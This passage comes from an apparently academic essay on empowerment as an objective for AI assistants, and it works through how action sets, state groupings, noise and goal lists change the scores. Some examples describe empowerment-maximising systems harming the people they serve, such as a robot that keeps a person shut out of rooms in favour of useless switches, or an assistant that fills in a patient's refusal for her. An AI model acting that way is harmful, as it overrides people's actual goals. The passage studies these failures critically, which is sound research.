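| Make only the first two training choices | 3 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| Consider four plans for the whole period | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Consider two options each term | 1 bit | 1 bit | 3 bits | 5 bits |

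Limiting the clerk to four plans for the whole period removes the training's long-run advantage. If the limit is instead two options each term, the Post loses its early advantage, because the clerk can no longer choose among all 8 shops at once. Either limit could reasonably describe a busy person, and someone who makes more mistakes on long menus might even benefit from a short one.

### Skill, effort and money

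Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair is in a house with 4 rooms downstairs and 12 upstairs. If the designer gives her the action set of an average visitor, the measure counts all 16 rooms as reachable, which gives her 4 bits, and a ramp adds nothing. This is a factual mistake about what her body can do. With her own action set, she can reach only the 4 downstairs rooms without the ramp, which gives her 2 bits, and the ramp raises this to 4.

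But suppose she could drag herself up the stairs in ten minutes, in pain and in front of guests. She can then physically reach all 16 rooms, so an AI system that counts everything physically possible again assigns no value to a ramp. The designer can give the ramp value only by deciding that crawling is too painful or humiliating to count as a way of getting upstairs. That is a judgment about what a person should have to put up with, and it favours her over someone who would gain more from another use of the money.

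Costs can enter the calculation explicitly. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, defines feasible empowerment by giving each action a cost c and each starting state s₀ a budget r. The person may use a sequence of n actions only if

c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(aₙ) ≤ r(s₀)

Feasible empowerment is the channel capacity over the sequences that pass this test. Suppose each term of the Course costs one unit of money, the Post costs nothing, and the person has two units saved. She can afford two terms, so the Course is worth 2 bits and the AI system chooses the Post. At a five-term horizon, the Course would be worth 5 bits to a richer person with the same talents, and the AI system would choose it for her.

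Including prices favours poor people in one way, because it gives the AI system a reason to find them money. Without prices, the poor student and the rich one both have 5 bits, and a scholarship raises neither score. But where the AI system can't change the budget, including prices leads it to send the poor student to the shop.

The budget rule is also open to dispute. Tsiokos points out that it uses only the starting budget, so the score can be too high or too low when resources change along the way. If the student could earn one unit a term from evening work, checking her budget each term would let her finish the Course, and the Course's score would return to 5 bits. She might also borrow from an uncle or skip meals. A designer who counts these as ways of paying will find poverty less confining than one who doesn't.

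Skill raises a similar problem because it can change. In Tsiokos's small simulated world, raising an agent's skill increased its median feasible empowerment from 0.73 to 1.34 bits. An AI assistant has to decide whether to credit a person with the skills she has now or those she could acquire. Estimates of what she could acquire usually come from the records of people like her. If few people from her school finish the Course, the assistant may credit her with only two of its choices and send her to the Post, which will make the school's record look worse. Crediting everyone with all five choices avoids this, but it also sends some people into training they will fail.

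### Forbidden, shameful and coerced actions

People can do some things that law, custom or another person forbids, and a designer has to decide whether the action set includes them. Suppose a dissident prints a banned newspaper. If the set excludes illegal actions, an AI system can take away her printing press without reducing her measured empowerment, because she had no permitted use for it. If the set includes illegal actions, every lock and guard reduces somebody's empowerment, and the AI system has a reason to help a burglar get past them. Most people would want to protect the dissident and stop the burglar, but a designer can't write an action set that does both without deciding which laws deserve respect.

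In some communities, a woman who leaves her husband is shamed and loses her parents, her friends and her standing. If the action set includes leaving, she counts as free to go, and the AI system gains little by finding her a safe place to live. If the set leaves it out, she counts as trapped, and the system gains a lot by drawing her away from her community, even if she would rather stay. Including the action therefore favours women who want to be left alone over those who want a way to escape.

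The formula does not distinguish a threat from an ordinary choice. A woman told by a robber to hand over her money or die has two possible outcomes, so she scores 1 bit, the same as a traveller choosing between two trains. A designer can remove refusal from her list of actions on the grounds that nobody could reasonably choose it, which lowers her score to zero. Refusal is harder to classify when an employer threatens to dismiss anyone who joins a union. A worker with savings could accept dismissal, but one whose rent is due tomorrow may have no real alternative to giving in. Keeping refusal on the list for both workers, or removing it for both, hides this difference.

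### What other people and the AI system will do

Many of a person's actions succeed only because someone else responds. A man who can't move his arms may employ a carer who cooks what he asks for and takes him where he wants to go. If the action set includes only what he can do with his own body, the carer's work is treated as part of his surroundings, and the AI system has no reason to protect her hours. If his instructions also count as actions, he can do most of what other people can, as long as she keeps coming to work. Disabled people who direct their own care would have good reason to prefer an action set that includes instructions.

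The opposite error is to credit a person with choices that someone else makes. Tsiokos includes a test case in which an outside schedule determines what happens. Wrongly modeling the schedule as the agent's action gives 1 bit of empowerment, while the correct model gives zero. The same error can arise with a casual worker whose employer sends her to a different warehouse each week. Her record shows varied movements, and treating them as her own choices would overstate her empowerment.

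Predictions of how others behave are factual, but the designer must still decide which behaviour to treat as fixed. If employers in one occupation reject disabled applicants, an AI system that treats this as fixed will steer a disabled person towards another occupation. If the system includes complaints and lawsuits among the actions open to her, the first occupation may stay within reach, though she would have to fight for it.

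The designer controls how the AI system responds to the person. Suppose the system would move her between the Post and the Course if she asked at the start of the first term. Whichever situation it first put her in, she could end up in any of 8 shops or 32 specialisms after five terms. Both situations would score log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits, so the system would have no reason to prefer either. If it assumed that it would ignore her requests, the scores would go back to 3 and 5 bits. A system that counts everything it would do on request as something she can do also has little reason to help her become able to do things without it.

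### Fences, drugs and human error

Critics of human empowerment as a goal for AI point out that people often choose to restrict options. They put fences at the top of stairs, limit the sale of dangerous drugs and design sockets that cover live wires. A perfectly rational person would seldom need such protection. The critics argue that an AI system needs a model of human irrationality to recognise the value of this protection, and that building one is as hard as the problem empowerment was supposed to avoid.

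A defender of the goal answered that long-run empowerment already covers these cases. Death, disability and addiction remove far more options than a fence does, so a barrier that prevents them increases empowerment over a lifetime. So does committing in advance to stay off an addictive drug. The defender added that if a child doesn't understand what the fence is for, the AI system should calculate her empowerment with its own better model of the world instead of hers.

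The calculation supports the critics. Suppose a child with a fence across the stairs could be in any of 16 places by the afternoon. Her empowerment is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Without the fence she could also be lying injured at the bottom, which makes 17 outcomes and 4.09 bits. Extending the horizon doesn't give the fence the higher score, because the maximum assumes that she falls only if she chooses to, and if she doesn't fall she keeps all her other options.

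The ranking changes if the model includes accidental falls. With a 5% chance that the child falls whatever she tries to do, the house without a fence scores 3.81 bits, less than the house with one. The two score the same when the chance is about 1.2%. The defender's "better model of the world" favours the fence only because it includes a forecast of the child's mistakes.

Still, this forecast is much easier to make than a full account of human values. Hospitals can count how often toddlers fall downstairs without knowing what any toddler wants. Drug use is a harder case. If an adult's decision to take a drug belongs in her action set, the drug adds an option, and the addiction that follows can't lower her score because she could have refused. If the model instead treats drug use as something that happens to a certain share of people like her, the drug lowers her score and the AI system will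 keep it from her. Whether the system lets a mountaineer climb also depends on which of these models it uses. We can learn from accident records how many climbers die, but not whether climbing is a mistake or a decision.

### Using the person's actual behaviour

Another way to avoid crediting people with impossible feats is to look at what they actually do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* defines effective empowerment as

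E = average of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the person's action at time t, sₜ is the current state, and s⁺ is the state at a random later time, which tends to be further in the future when γ is close to 1. The researchers used the person's actual behaviour because an assistant can observe it, but can't sample every more skilful strategy the person might have followed. Their program learns features of states that show how much an action changes the future.

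Someone who always presses the same button at the faulty panel has no effective empowerment, so the measure gives higher values to people whose behaviour varies. If a woman has walked past the same library for years because she believes it isn't for people like her, the measure does not count her ability to enter, and an assistant's score does not fall when the library closes. An emergency exit also adds nothing to the measure until somebody uses it.

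The paper nevertheless gives a mathematical argument that effective empowerment serves people's interests. It proves that, for a discount factor close enough to 1, √E ≤ (β/e) × J, where E is effective empowerment, J is the reward the person obtains, averaged over the goals she might have, and β describes how reliably she chooses better actions over worse ones. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward. The proof assumes that her possible rewards are spread uniformly over all states and that every state remains reachable. Neither assumption fits human life well, since people care about some things far more than others and can't return from death.

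The experiments are encouraging but limited. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game, the assistant worked with a program trained to imitate human players. In the most cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 with an assistant that acted at random and 5.1 with Du and colleagues' method. The pair also scored highest in the other two kitchens, by smaller margins. No people took part, and the assistant could observe all of its partner's actions, which would be difficult outside a game.

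The researchers also warn that empowerment can conflict with a person's goals. Having a child leaves a couple with fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to hinder them from having one for that reason. Measuring empowerment from actual behaviour doesn't remove the conflict, because the couple's behaviour also becomes less varied once they have a baby to feed at fixed hours.

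### Predictable text in a coding assistant

Ellis and colleagues applied effective empowerment to their coding assistant with a discount factor of 0, so the objective includes the influence of the next stretch of text the programmer writes but not that of her later actions. They then replaced the next text's influence with an upper bound, the uncertainty about what she will write. By this standard, writing predictable text gives her almost no empowerment, so the assistant should write it for her.

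The assistant was trained on 4,138 programming problems, each with a solution written by another language model standing in for a human. Each solution was cut at a random point, and a model estimated the probability of the text after the cut. The assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold, and then to stop.

A language model again played the programmer in simulated tests on 554 problems. It solved 17.6% of them with the empowerment assistant and 7.0% with the best alternative built on the same model. With a different simulated programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%. The study with 18 people compared the assistant with an untrained one limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion.

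| | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants may have preferred the empowerment assistant partly because it interrupted them less, but the simulations suggest that brevity doesn't fully explain its success. An untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens had 65% of its suggestions accepted, close to the empowerment assistant's 67%, but with its help the simulated programmer solved only 6.4% of the problems. All the problems came from programming competitions, so the results may not apply to ordinary software.

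The threshold determines how much of the work belongs to the person. In the main simulations, the assistant trained on text with a probability above about 80%. In the human study the threshold was about 6%, which let the assistant write much less obvious text. The researchers picked that value after a pilot study in which people tended to like it. This was a sensible way to tune a coding tool, but it means the pilot participants' preferences, not the theory of empowerment, set the boundary between routine text and a real decision.

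Treating predictable choices as unimportant works well for the repetitive parts of a program, but less well for a patient whose religion forbids blood transfusions. Anyone who knows her can predict that she will refuse one, yet the refusal may be the most important thing she ever does. Channel capacity counts her as having a choice because she could consent. An assistant trained on predictability would treat her answer as routine and fill it in for her. The same assistant would leave a variable's name to the programmer, because the name may be hard to guess even when it makes no difference to what the program does.

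Who does the predicting also matters. In a summary for general readers, Ellis and colleagues describe training on text that the assistant predicts with high confidence "every human would write". The prediction comes from a model of many people's writing, so the assistant will tend to suit programmers with common habits. A programmer with an unusual style has to reject more suggestions. She can do that in a code editor, but the researchers also propose assistants that take predictable actions automatically, and she might find out about those actions only afterwards.

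Setting the discount factor to zero also assumes that the later effects of a choice don't matter. Suppose a programmer starts by choosing how to store her data, and nearly everyone in her position picks the same format. The assistant will write that line for her, even though the choice may determine what she can easily build for the next two years. The theorem linking effective empowerment to reward does not cover this case, because it applies when the discount factor is close to 1.

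## Grouping world states: which differences count

Every action changes the world in many ways, and the grouping of world states determines which of these changes count as different outcomes. For example, a woman who walks to a job interview may get a new job, but she also wears down her shoes, stirs up dust in the corridor and leaves a fingerprint on the door.

### Why full detail doesn't work

Counting every difference between world states is itself a value choice, because it can rank trivial powers above important ones. Suppose a person can push each of 40 grains of dust to the left or the right side of a table. She can produce 2⁴⁰ arrangements, so the dust gives her 40 bits. A free choice among a million careers would give her just under 20. If an AI system maximising this measure had to take away one of these powers, it would take away the choice of career. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues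 point out that people care whether a room is clean and not where each particle lies, so a system that maximises capacity is rewarded for influence nobody wants.

With still more detail, the measure stops ranking situations. Every movement disturbs the air a little differently, so at complete physical detail each sequence of movements leads to its own state. Someone who can make any of 5 movements at each of 60 moments has 5⁶⁰ sequences, or 139 bits, and so does a prisoner who can make the same movements in her cell. Salge and colleagues describe this as the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which agents that can sense and do everything find no structure in their world and need limits before any state looks better than another. At the other extreme, putting all states into one group gives everyone 0 bits.

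Even if a measure keeps every detail of the world state, a long horizon removes some trivial differences without any decision by the designer. Air currents soon scramble dust, for example, so nobody can reliably control where the grains will lie next year. But other trivial differences last. A page on which someone has written 1,000 digits keeps for decades, and she could have written any of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such pages. That is 3,322 bits, far more than her choice of career, town and friends provides. Unless the designer puts all the filled pages into one group, an AI system could raise her long-run empowerment more by supplying her with paper and pens than by helping her find work.

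### What merging states does to the score

Merging states never raises empowerment. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which says that nobody can add information about a source by processing the signal it sent. Let g be the grouping, so that g(S′) is the outcome to which the later state S′ belongs. For any way of choosing the actions,

I(A; S′) = I(A; g(S′)) + I(A; S′ | g(S′))

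The last term is the information about the action that grouping discards. It can't be negative, so the grouped information I(A; g(S′)) can't exceed I(A; S′). This holds for every way of choosing the actions, including the one that maximises the grouped information, so the grouped capacity can't exceed the full capacity. Where nothing depends on chance, the theorem reduces to the fact that merging reachable states can't increase their number.

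The discarded term is zero when the person can't influence the details. For example, merging sunny and rainy days doesn't reduce anyone's empowerment. Salge and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment that shows the same thing with an agent and a box on a grid. The agent's empowerment is the same everywhere if it can't move the box, whether or not it can sense it, but sensing the box matters when the agent can push it, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places.

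In two steps on open ground, an agent can reach 13 cells. Beside a box that it can push, it can still reach 13 cells, but it can reach 3 of them with the box in either of two positions, which makes 16 outcomes. Both places score 3.70 bits if the grouping ignores the box, but the place beside the box scores 4 bits if the grouping includes it. Suppose a pillar two cells away on the agent's other side then puts one cell out of reach. The place beside the box now has 12 outcomes and ranks below open ground if the grouping ignores the box, but has 15 and ranks above open ground if the grouping includes it.

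Salge and colleagues conclude that which state has the highest empowerment may depend on the agent's sensors as well as on how the world works. They recommend using this to control what an agent does. For example, a designer who wants an agent to concentrate on changing its location could compute empowerment from a location sensor alone. This is sound engineering advice, but it also means that a designer can give an agent something close to a goal by choosing which differences between states count.

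*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) defines empowerment over whatever division of states the designer picks, and proves that merging states into coarser groups lowers empowerment by at most the uncertainty that remains about the detailed outcome once an observer knows its group. In a world without chance, if no group contains more than k of the outcomes a person can reach, she loses at most log₂ k bits. Merging outcomes in pairs therefore removes at most 1 bit, so it can't reverse the ranking of two situations whose empowerment differs by more than that. It can reverse the ranking when the difference is smaller, because one situation may lose the full bit while the other loses nothing.

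Csaky also shows that a designer who maximises one score when a different one was appropriate loses at most the spread, across the available options, in the difference between the two scores. If a grouping lowered every situation's score by exactly 2 bits, the ranking would be unchanged. A designer therefore can't defend a grouping by showing that it barely changes the score of the situation the AI system chooses, because the scores of the rejected situations matter too.

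The inequality also means that the grouping can't be chosen by maximising empowerment. Splitting an outcome in two never lowers the score, so a search for the grouping with the highest empowerment would end at full detail. Salge and colleagues report that researchers who evolved a simulated agent's sensors towards higher empowerment applied a small penalty for each sensor to prevent this. The sensors then adapted to where the agent started. Near the centre of its world they formed a patch that detected position, and far from the centre they formed a kind of compass that detected only direction. The researchers had to set the penalty per sensor as a further parameter, because empowerment doesn't determine its size.

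### The Post and the Course, by occupation and by place

If the designer groups the person's possible positions by occupation, the 8 shops count as one outcome because she is a clerk in all of them. The Post then gives her log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and the Course gives her 1 bit, for her first choice between two occupations. If the designer groups positions by place instead, the 8 shops are 8 outcomes, so the Post gives her log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The Course gives her 0 bits because it keeps her in one building.

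These scores are the same at every horizon. An AI system that groups states by occupation puts her on the Course whether it looks one term ahead or ten, and one that groups them by place always puts her in the Post. The result here therefore depends on the grouping, however the system weighs her present against her future.

| What counts as a different outcome | Post, one term | Course, one term | Post, five terms | Course, five terms |
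|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every position | 3 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits | 5 bits |
| Occupation | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Occupation and specialism | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 5 bits |
| Place | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Occupation and place together | 3 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits | 1 bit |

Counting both occupation and place, which looks like a fair compromise, puts her in the Post at every horizon. The Post offers 8 combinations, all with the same occupation, and the Course offers 2, both in the same place. The Post scores higher because the designer has divided places more finely than occupations. If the 8 shops lie in two towns and the designer counts towns, they tie at 1 bit each. If the designer counts regions and all the shops are in one region, the Course scores higher.

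The number of categories along each dimension therefore acts as an implicit weight. Official lists of occupations usually range from a few broad classes to hundreds of job titles, and maps can divide places into anything from streets to countries. A designer who combined detailed job titles with broad regions would favour people's freedom to change work over their freedom to move. This could happen even if both sources were accurate, because neither was designed to decide how much each freedom should count.

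The grouping meets all three conditions for carrying a value choice. The facts about the shops and the training are not in dispute, changing the grouping reverses the ranking, and the reasons for preferring one grouping concern what matters in a life. Someone whose mother is ill in a town with one of the shops has good reason to count places, while someone who has spent ten years behind a counter has good reason to count occupations. The AI system has no information about which of them it is assisting, so it uses the designer's grouping instead.

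### Noise as a grouping

Many quantities in a person's life, such as temperature, income and distance, vary continuously. Du and colleagues note that counting distinct states becomes meaningless for these. A real number has infinitely many digits, so a person who could set and read a dial exactly would have infinite empowerment. To get a finite value, the designer has to limit the precision.

Rounding is the simplest way to group states, but it creates false differences. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while the designer rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to different numbers. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1. The agent therefore looks more empowered at 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere. An AI system that counted moves between postal districts would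 make the same mistake about a man who lives beside a boundary, since he could change district by crossing the road. It would not be a mistake if the boundary also determined which school his children could attend, because crossing it would then change something he might care about.

Most researchers add random noise instead. They assume that whoever observes the outcome sees it slightly blurred, usually by noise with a normal (Gaussian) distribution. For a quantity that varies along one dimension, the capacity is then

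½ log₂(1 + P / noise)

P is the variance of the effects the person can produce, "noise" is the variance of the blur, and the contributions of separate dimensions are added. Differences between outcomes hardly count if they are much smaller than the blur. The noise therefore groups similar outcomes without sharp boundaries, and less noise makes the grouping finer.

In one situation, a person can vary one thing widely, such as the temperature of her flat, with P = 100. In another, she can vary two things a little, such as the temperature and the lighting, with P = 5 for each.

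| Variance of the noise | One dimension, P = 100 | Two dimensions, P = 5 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 0.01 | 6.64 bits | 8.97 bits |

Changing only the noise reverses the order of the two situations, which tie when the noise variance is about 0.28. Cutting the variance by a factor of 100 makes the blur ten times narrower, which adds about 3.3 bits for each dimension the person can control well, so the situation with two dimensions gains nearly twice as much as the other. Reducing the noise therefore shifts the ranking from favouring one large freedom to favouring several small ones.

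The formula contains only the ratio of P to the noise, so reducing the noise has the same effect as making the person stronger. An engineer can measure both in a robot, but in a measure of a person's empowerment, the noise usually stands for how large a difference must be before the designer thinks it worth counting. Testing the person's senses wouldn't settle how large that is, because how easily she notices a difference doesn't show how much it matters to her. She may hear that a piano is slightly out of tune but fail to notice that her pension has lost a fifth of its value.

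*C-STEP* (2026), which computes empowerment for mobile robots, argues that the amount of noise doesn't change which state is most empowered, because noise that blurs every outcome equally subtracts the same constant from every state's score. The derivation assumes that blurring doesn't widen the spread of outcomes, which is nearly true when the noise is small compared with the person's effects in every direction. The assumption fails in the example of the flat, because in the first situation she has no control over the lighting, so even slight noise is larger than her effect on it. The argument therefore covers comparisons between situations that offer the same kinds of control, with little noise, but the hard comparisons between parts of a life involve different kinds of control.

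### Sensors and units

Some recent work states the grouping explicitly. Tsiokos includes it in the definition as a "lens" that can show an agent's position while deliberately hiding finer details. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* gives each agent a sensor matrix C, which converts the full state X into the sensed outcome Y = CX. C specifies which parts of its future the agent seeks to control. If a person's state were two numbers, place and income, changing C from (1, 0) to (0, 1) would change the sensed outcome from place to income.

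The paper's main experiment simulates a flock of 125 agents, each of which senses and tries to control only its own heading. The flock divides into two streams moving in opposite directions. In earlier work by other researchers, agents that maximised the number of different views they could reach flocked together and flew the same way. According to the paper, the precise choice of sensors matters, and other sensors should produce other kinds of collective behaviour. That is likely, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors, because the earlier agents also used a different measure and planning method.

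The size of the numbers in the matrix matters as well as their position. Multiplying a row by 10 multiplies the variance of that sensed quantity by 100. If the noise is unchanged, this has exactly the same effect as cutting the noise from 1 to 0.01, which reversed the ranking of the two situations in the flat. A designer could accidentally cause this reversal by recording the same quantities in a unit ten times smaller and leaving the noise at its default value.

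Units matter even more in methods that replace empowerment with the spread of possible results. Du and colleagues' Lunar Lander copilot used the variance of the numbers describing the final states. Suppose an assistant similarly scores a person's situation by adding the variance of where she might live to the variance of what she might earn. In one situation the standard deviations are 3 kilometres and £1,000, and in another they are 1 kilometre and £2,000. With distance in kilometres and income in thousands of pounds, the totals are 9 + 1 = 10 and 1 + 4 = 5, so the first situation ranks higher. Switching income to hundreds of pounds changes the totals to 9 + 100 = 109 and 1 + 400 = 401, so the second ranks higher.

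Variance also gives more weight to extremes. Suppose one person can be only at the two ends of a 10-kilometre road, and another can be at any of its 11 kilometre marks. If each person's possible positions are equally likely, the first has a variance of 25 and the second a variance of 10. Counting outcomes ranks the second person higher, with 3.46 bits to the first person's 1 bit.

Du and colleagues describe their version as a fast, rough substitute that assumes small noise of the same size everywhere. On the grid with the heavy blocks, using it instead of true empowerment raised the average number of steps to the goal from 4.8 to 6.71 when the person started at the centre, and from 5.24 to 8.79 when she started in a corner. She also failed in 1% of the corner trials, because the less accurate measure occasionally led the assistant to block the goal. The loss is small on a grid, where all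 the numbers are positions in the same unit, but the test doesn't show how the substitute would behave with quantities as different as distance and income.

### The board of switches

A bad grouping can defeat the purpose of the measure. The clearest proof is an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, in which a board of 7 switches scored higher than real assistance when they counted whole paths. A person starts in a hub with the board beside her and 4 rooms around it. Her goal is to be in a particular room, but the robot doesn't know which one. At each step she can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait, and once she enters a room she stays there. The robot can either make the switches work and keep the doors shut, or open the doors and freeze the switches.

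When the switches work, she has 8 distinguishable actions at each step (7 flips, and waiting, which has the same effect as trying a shut door). Each sequence of these actions produces a different path of states, so three steps allow 8³ = 512 paths, or 9 bits. When the doors work, she can enter any of 4 rooms at any of 3 steps, or wait throughout, which gives 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises her empowerment therefore shuts her out of all 4 rooms, even though it could have guaranteed her entry to any of them.

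For N goals, m switches and T steps, the scores are

Board: T log₂(m + 1)

Assistance: log₂(NT + 1)

The board always scores higher if it has at least one more switch than there are goals, and the gap grows without limit as the designer adds switches or steps. The person could use the switches to signal which room she wants, but naming one of 4 rooms takes only 2 bits, and in this example the robot would still keep the doors shut.

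Suppose the designer puts all positions of the switches into one group. With the board, she stays in the hub whatever she does, so every path looks the same and her score falls to 0. With assistance, the switches never move, so her score stays at 3.70 bits. The robot therefore opens the doors.

| What counts as a different outcome | Board | Assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path, with every switch | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
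| Whole path, without the switches | 0 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Final state, with every switch | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Final state, with only the number of switches turned on | 2 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Final state, without the switches | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |

The last three rows show that counting whole paths doesn't cause the problem. In three steps she can leave the board in 64 different arrangements, but she can be in only 5 places. The designer can also correct the ranking without ignoring the switches completely. When the measure uses only the final state, it is enough to count how many switches are on, not which ones.

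The correction works because the designer already knows that the switches are worthless to her. If they were the keys of a device that a paralysed woman uses to speak, the same merging would leave her ability to speak out of the calculation, and the robot would lose nothing by disconnecting the device. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that their results depend on the list of candidate goals and that they did not consider goals outside it, so the board is useless only relative to that list.

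Csaky constructed a similar problem for an agent acting for itself. The agent must learn a hidden 4-bit quantity to do its task, but it can instead control an irrelevant 8-bit quantity. An agent that maximised plain empowerment chose the irrelevant quantity and succeeded at the task in 6.2% of cases, the rate expected from guessing among 16 possibilities. Csaky's alternative method, which succeeded every time, counts control over something only if it would help the agent learn what it needs to know or change its later reward. Because the comparison used exact calculation, the failure came from the objective, not from poor planning. The alternative method requires someone to specify in advance which differences are relevant, a choice Csaky calls "a normative task-design problem".

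Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *What Is Worth Representing?*, which presents a theory of how people build mental models. They define a version of empowerment in which the actions are changes to one's own model of the world and the outcomes are the models that could result. Applied exactly, this definition counts two models as different even when they lead to the same behaviour, so someone who could write one model in 16 equivalent ways would have 4 bits of empowerment. In their experiments, they therefore compared models only by which goals a person could achieve with them, which puts the 16 versions in one group and lowers the score to 0.

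They also observed which level of detail people choose for themselves. Seventy participants learned how the temperature, colour and weight of flasks affected one another, and at every step they could observe the results at a coarse, medium or fine level. Finer observations distinguished more values but contained more noise. Participants chose the medium level 43% of the time, the fine level 38% and the coarse level 19%. Use of the medium level rose from 35% to 46% across four tasks, and people who used it more also achieved slightly more of the test goals, with a correlation of 0.24.

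The correlation is weak, and the researchers don't treat it as evidence of causation. The medium level was also the one that suited the goals in this task. This matters for the choice of grouping because people seem to move towards the distinctions their goals require. A cook and a chemist looking at the same pan, for example, would count different outcomes. A designer who copied someone's own grouping would therefore be copying part of what that person wants.

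### Groupings that neural networks learn

In large or realistic settings, the grouping comes from a neural network instead of being written by hand. The network compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, and a program computes empowerment from those numbers. Two states that the network compresses to nearly the same list count as nearly the same outcome. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses learned features of this kind to estimate a person's influence.

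*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in enough detail to show where the choice happens. The network's encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a short list of numbers. A second part tries to rebuild the observation from the list, and a third predicts a later list from the current one and the actions in between. Training reduces the sum of two errors, or losses, one for rebuilding the observation and one for predicting the later list. The method then applies the formula for Gaussian noise to the compressed numbers.

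Which differences the network keeps depends on the rebuilding error, which sums squared errors over the whole image and so gives more weight to things that cover more pixels. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, a door key that covers 4 pixels takes up about a thousandth of the picture, while a curtain that covers 1,024 takes up a quarter. A network that can store only a few numbers per image will keep the curtain and may drop the key. An assistant that computed a person's empowerment from what the network kept could count her ability to open and close the curtain, but fail to distinguish having her key from being locked out.

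The prediction error, by contrast, favours features that respond to actions in a simple, predictable way. The network could reduce this error to zero by giving every image the same list, which would put the whole world into one group, but the rebuilding error prevents that. Zhao and colleagues add the two errors with equal weight, and a different weighting could keep different details. Training also sets the scale of the compressed numbers, which determines how large each difference is compared with the noise in the formula.

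The training data matter as much as the loss, because training doesn't teach a network to represent a difference that never appears in its examples. If the recordings come from the homes of people who can walk, they may contain no ramps, and the network may give a house with a ramp almost the same list as one without. The assistant would then calculate no gain from installing a ramp, even if its action set correctly described what a person in a wheelchair can do.

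None of this caused trouble in the researchers' test, in which the method learned to balance a simulated pendulum from images. The pendulum was the main thing that moved, so a network that kept the most visible changes also kept the important ones. Visibility is a less reliable guide to importance in human surroundings, where a signature, a pill or a locked door can change a person's life without changing many pixels.

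The same problem arises when states are described in language. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses written records of what AI agents observed and did to estimate how much influence they have, as a measure of their general ability. Applying such a method to people would require a rule for when two descriptions report the same state. "The tenant may stay" and "the tenant may not stay" differ by one word, while two accounts of the same quiet afternoon may share hardly any. A network that grouped descriptions by wording would merge the two tenancy outcomes and count the two accounts of the afternoon as different outcomes. The designer could not tell from the resulting score in bits that the tenancy outcomes had been merged.

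## Replacing states with a list of possible goals

A designer can keep trivial influence, such as control over the board of switches, out of the score by counting the goals a person could attain instead of the states she could bring about. Heitzig and Potham proposed the first version of goal-based power in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised it in their 2026 paper. The AI system starts from a list of goals that a person might have and works out how well she could attain each one if she wanted it. It doesn't guess which goal she actually has.

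Most of the settings have counterparts in this measure. A discount factor replaces the horizon, a model of the person's behaviour replaces the action set, and the goal list replaces the grouping. The measure also adds an exponent that determines how much more a reliable chance counts than an unreliable one.

### The chance of attaining one goal

A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what she wanted. "Be a nurse", for example, is the set of all states in which she is a nurse, wherever she lives. For each goal g, the AI system calculates her capability C in the present state s:

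- C = 1 if s already belongs to g
- C = 0 if the process has ended and s does not belong to g
- C = γ × (the average of C over the possible next states) otherwise

Here γ is the discount factor, so C is the probability that she attains the goal, reduced for delay. If γ is 0.9, C is 0.81 for a goal she is certain to attain in two steps, and 0.45 for a goal she has an even chance of attaining at the next step and no chance of attaining later.

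The average depends on how she would act if she wanted g. The model of her behaviour can include ignorance, habits, mistakes and social expectations, so a safe whose code she has never seen no longer needs special treatment. The model also covers things she never does. For the woman who has walked past the library for years, the designer must specify what she would do if she wanted to go in, which nobody can observe while she doesn't want to. If the model predicts that she would stay outside anyway, closing the library still doesn't lower her measured empowerment.

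Heitzig and Potham support the formula for C with six axioms, conditions they think any such measure should meet. C must depend only on how probable each course of events is. It must be 0 only when she can't reach the goal, and 1 only when she has already attained it. Under the other axioms, the system can calculate C from its values one step later, and better prospects at that step always mean a higher C. The axioms don't determine a single formula, because they allow any rule that transforms the later values, averages them and transforms the result, within certain limits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this and call taking the simplest rule a "pragmatic choice".

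The formula also treats a goal as attained once the person reaches it, even if she loses it at the next step. A homeless man who could get a flat for one night would get full credit for "have a home" as soon as he moved in. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend the measure to goals about a whole period, such as never entering a certain room. Under their definition, discounting runs until success is guaranteed, which for such a goal is the end of the period, so keeping something gets less weight than getting it. With a γ of 0.9 and a period of ten steps, someone certain to stay out of the room has a C of only 0.35.

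### Adding up the goals

The person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals on the list, and ζ (zeta) is the new exponent. If she could attain any of k goals immediately and with certainty, then I = log₂ k, as in the counting rule.

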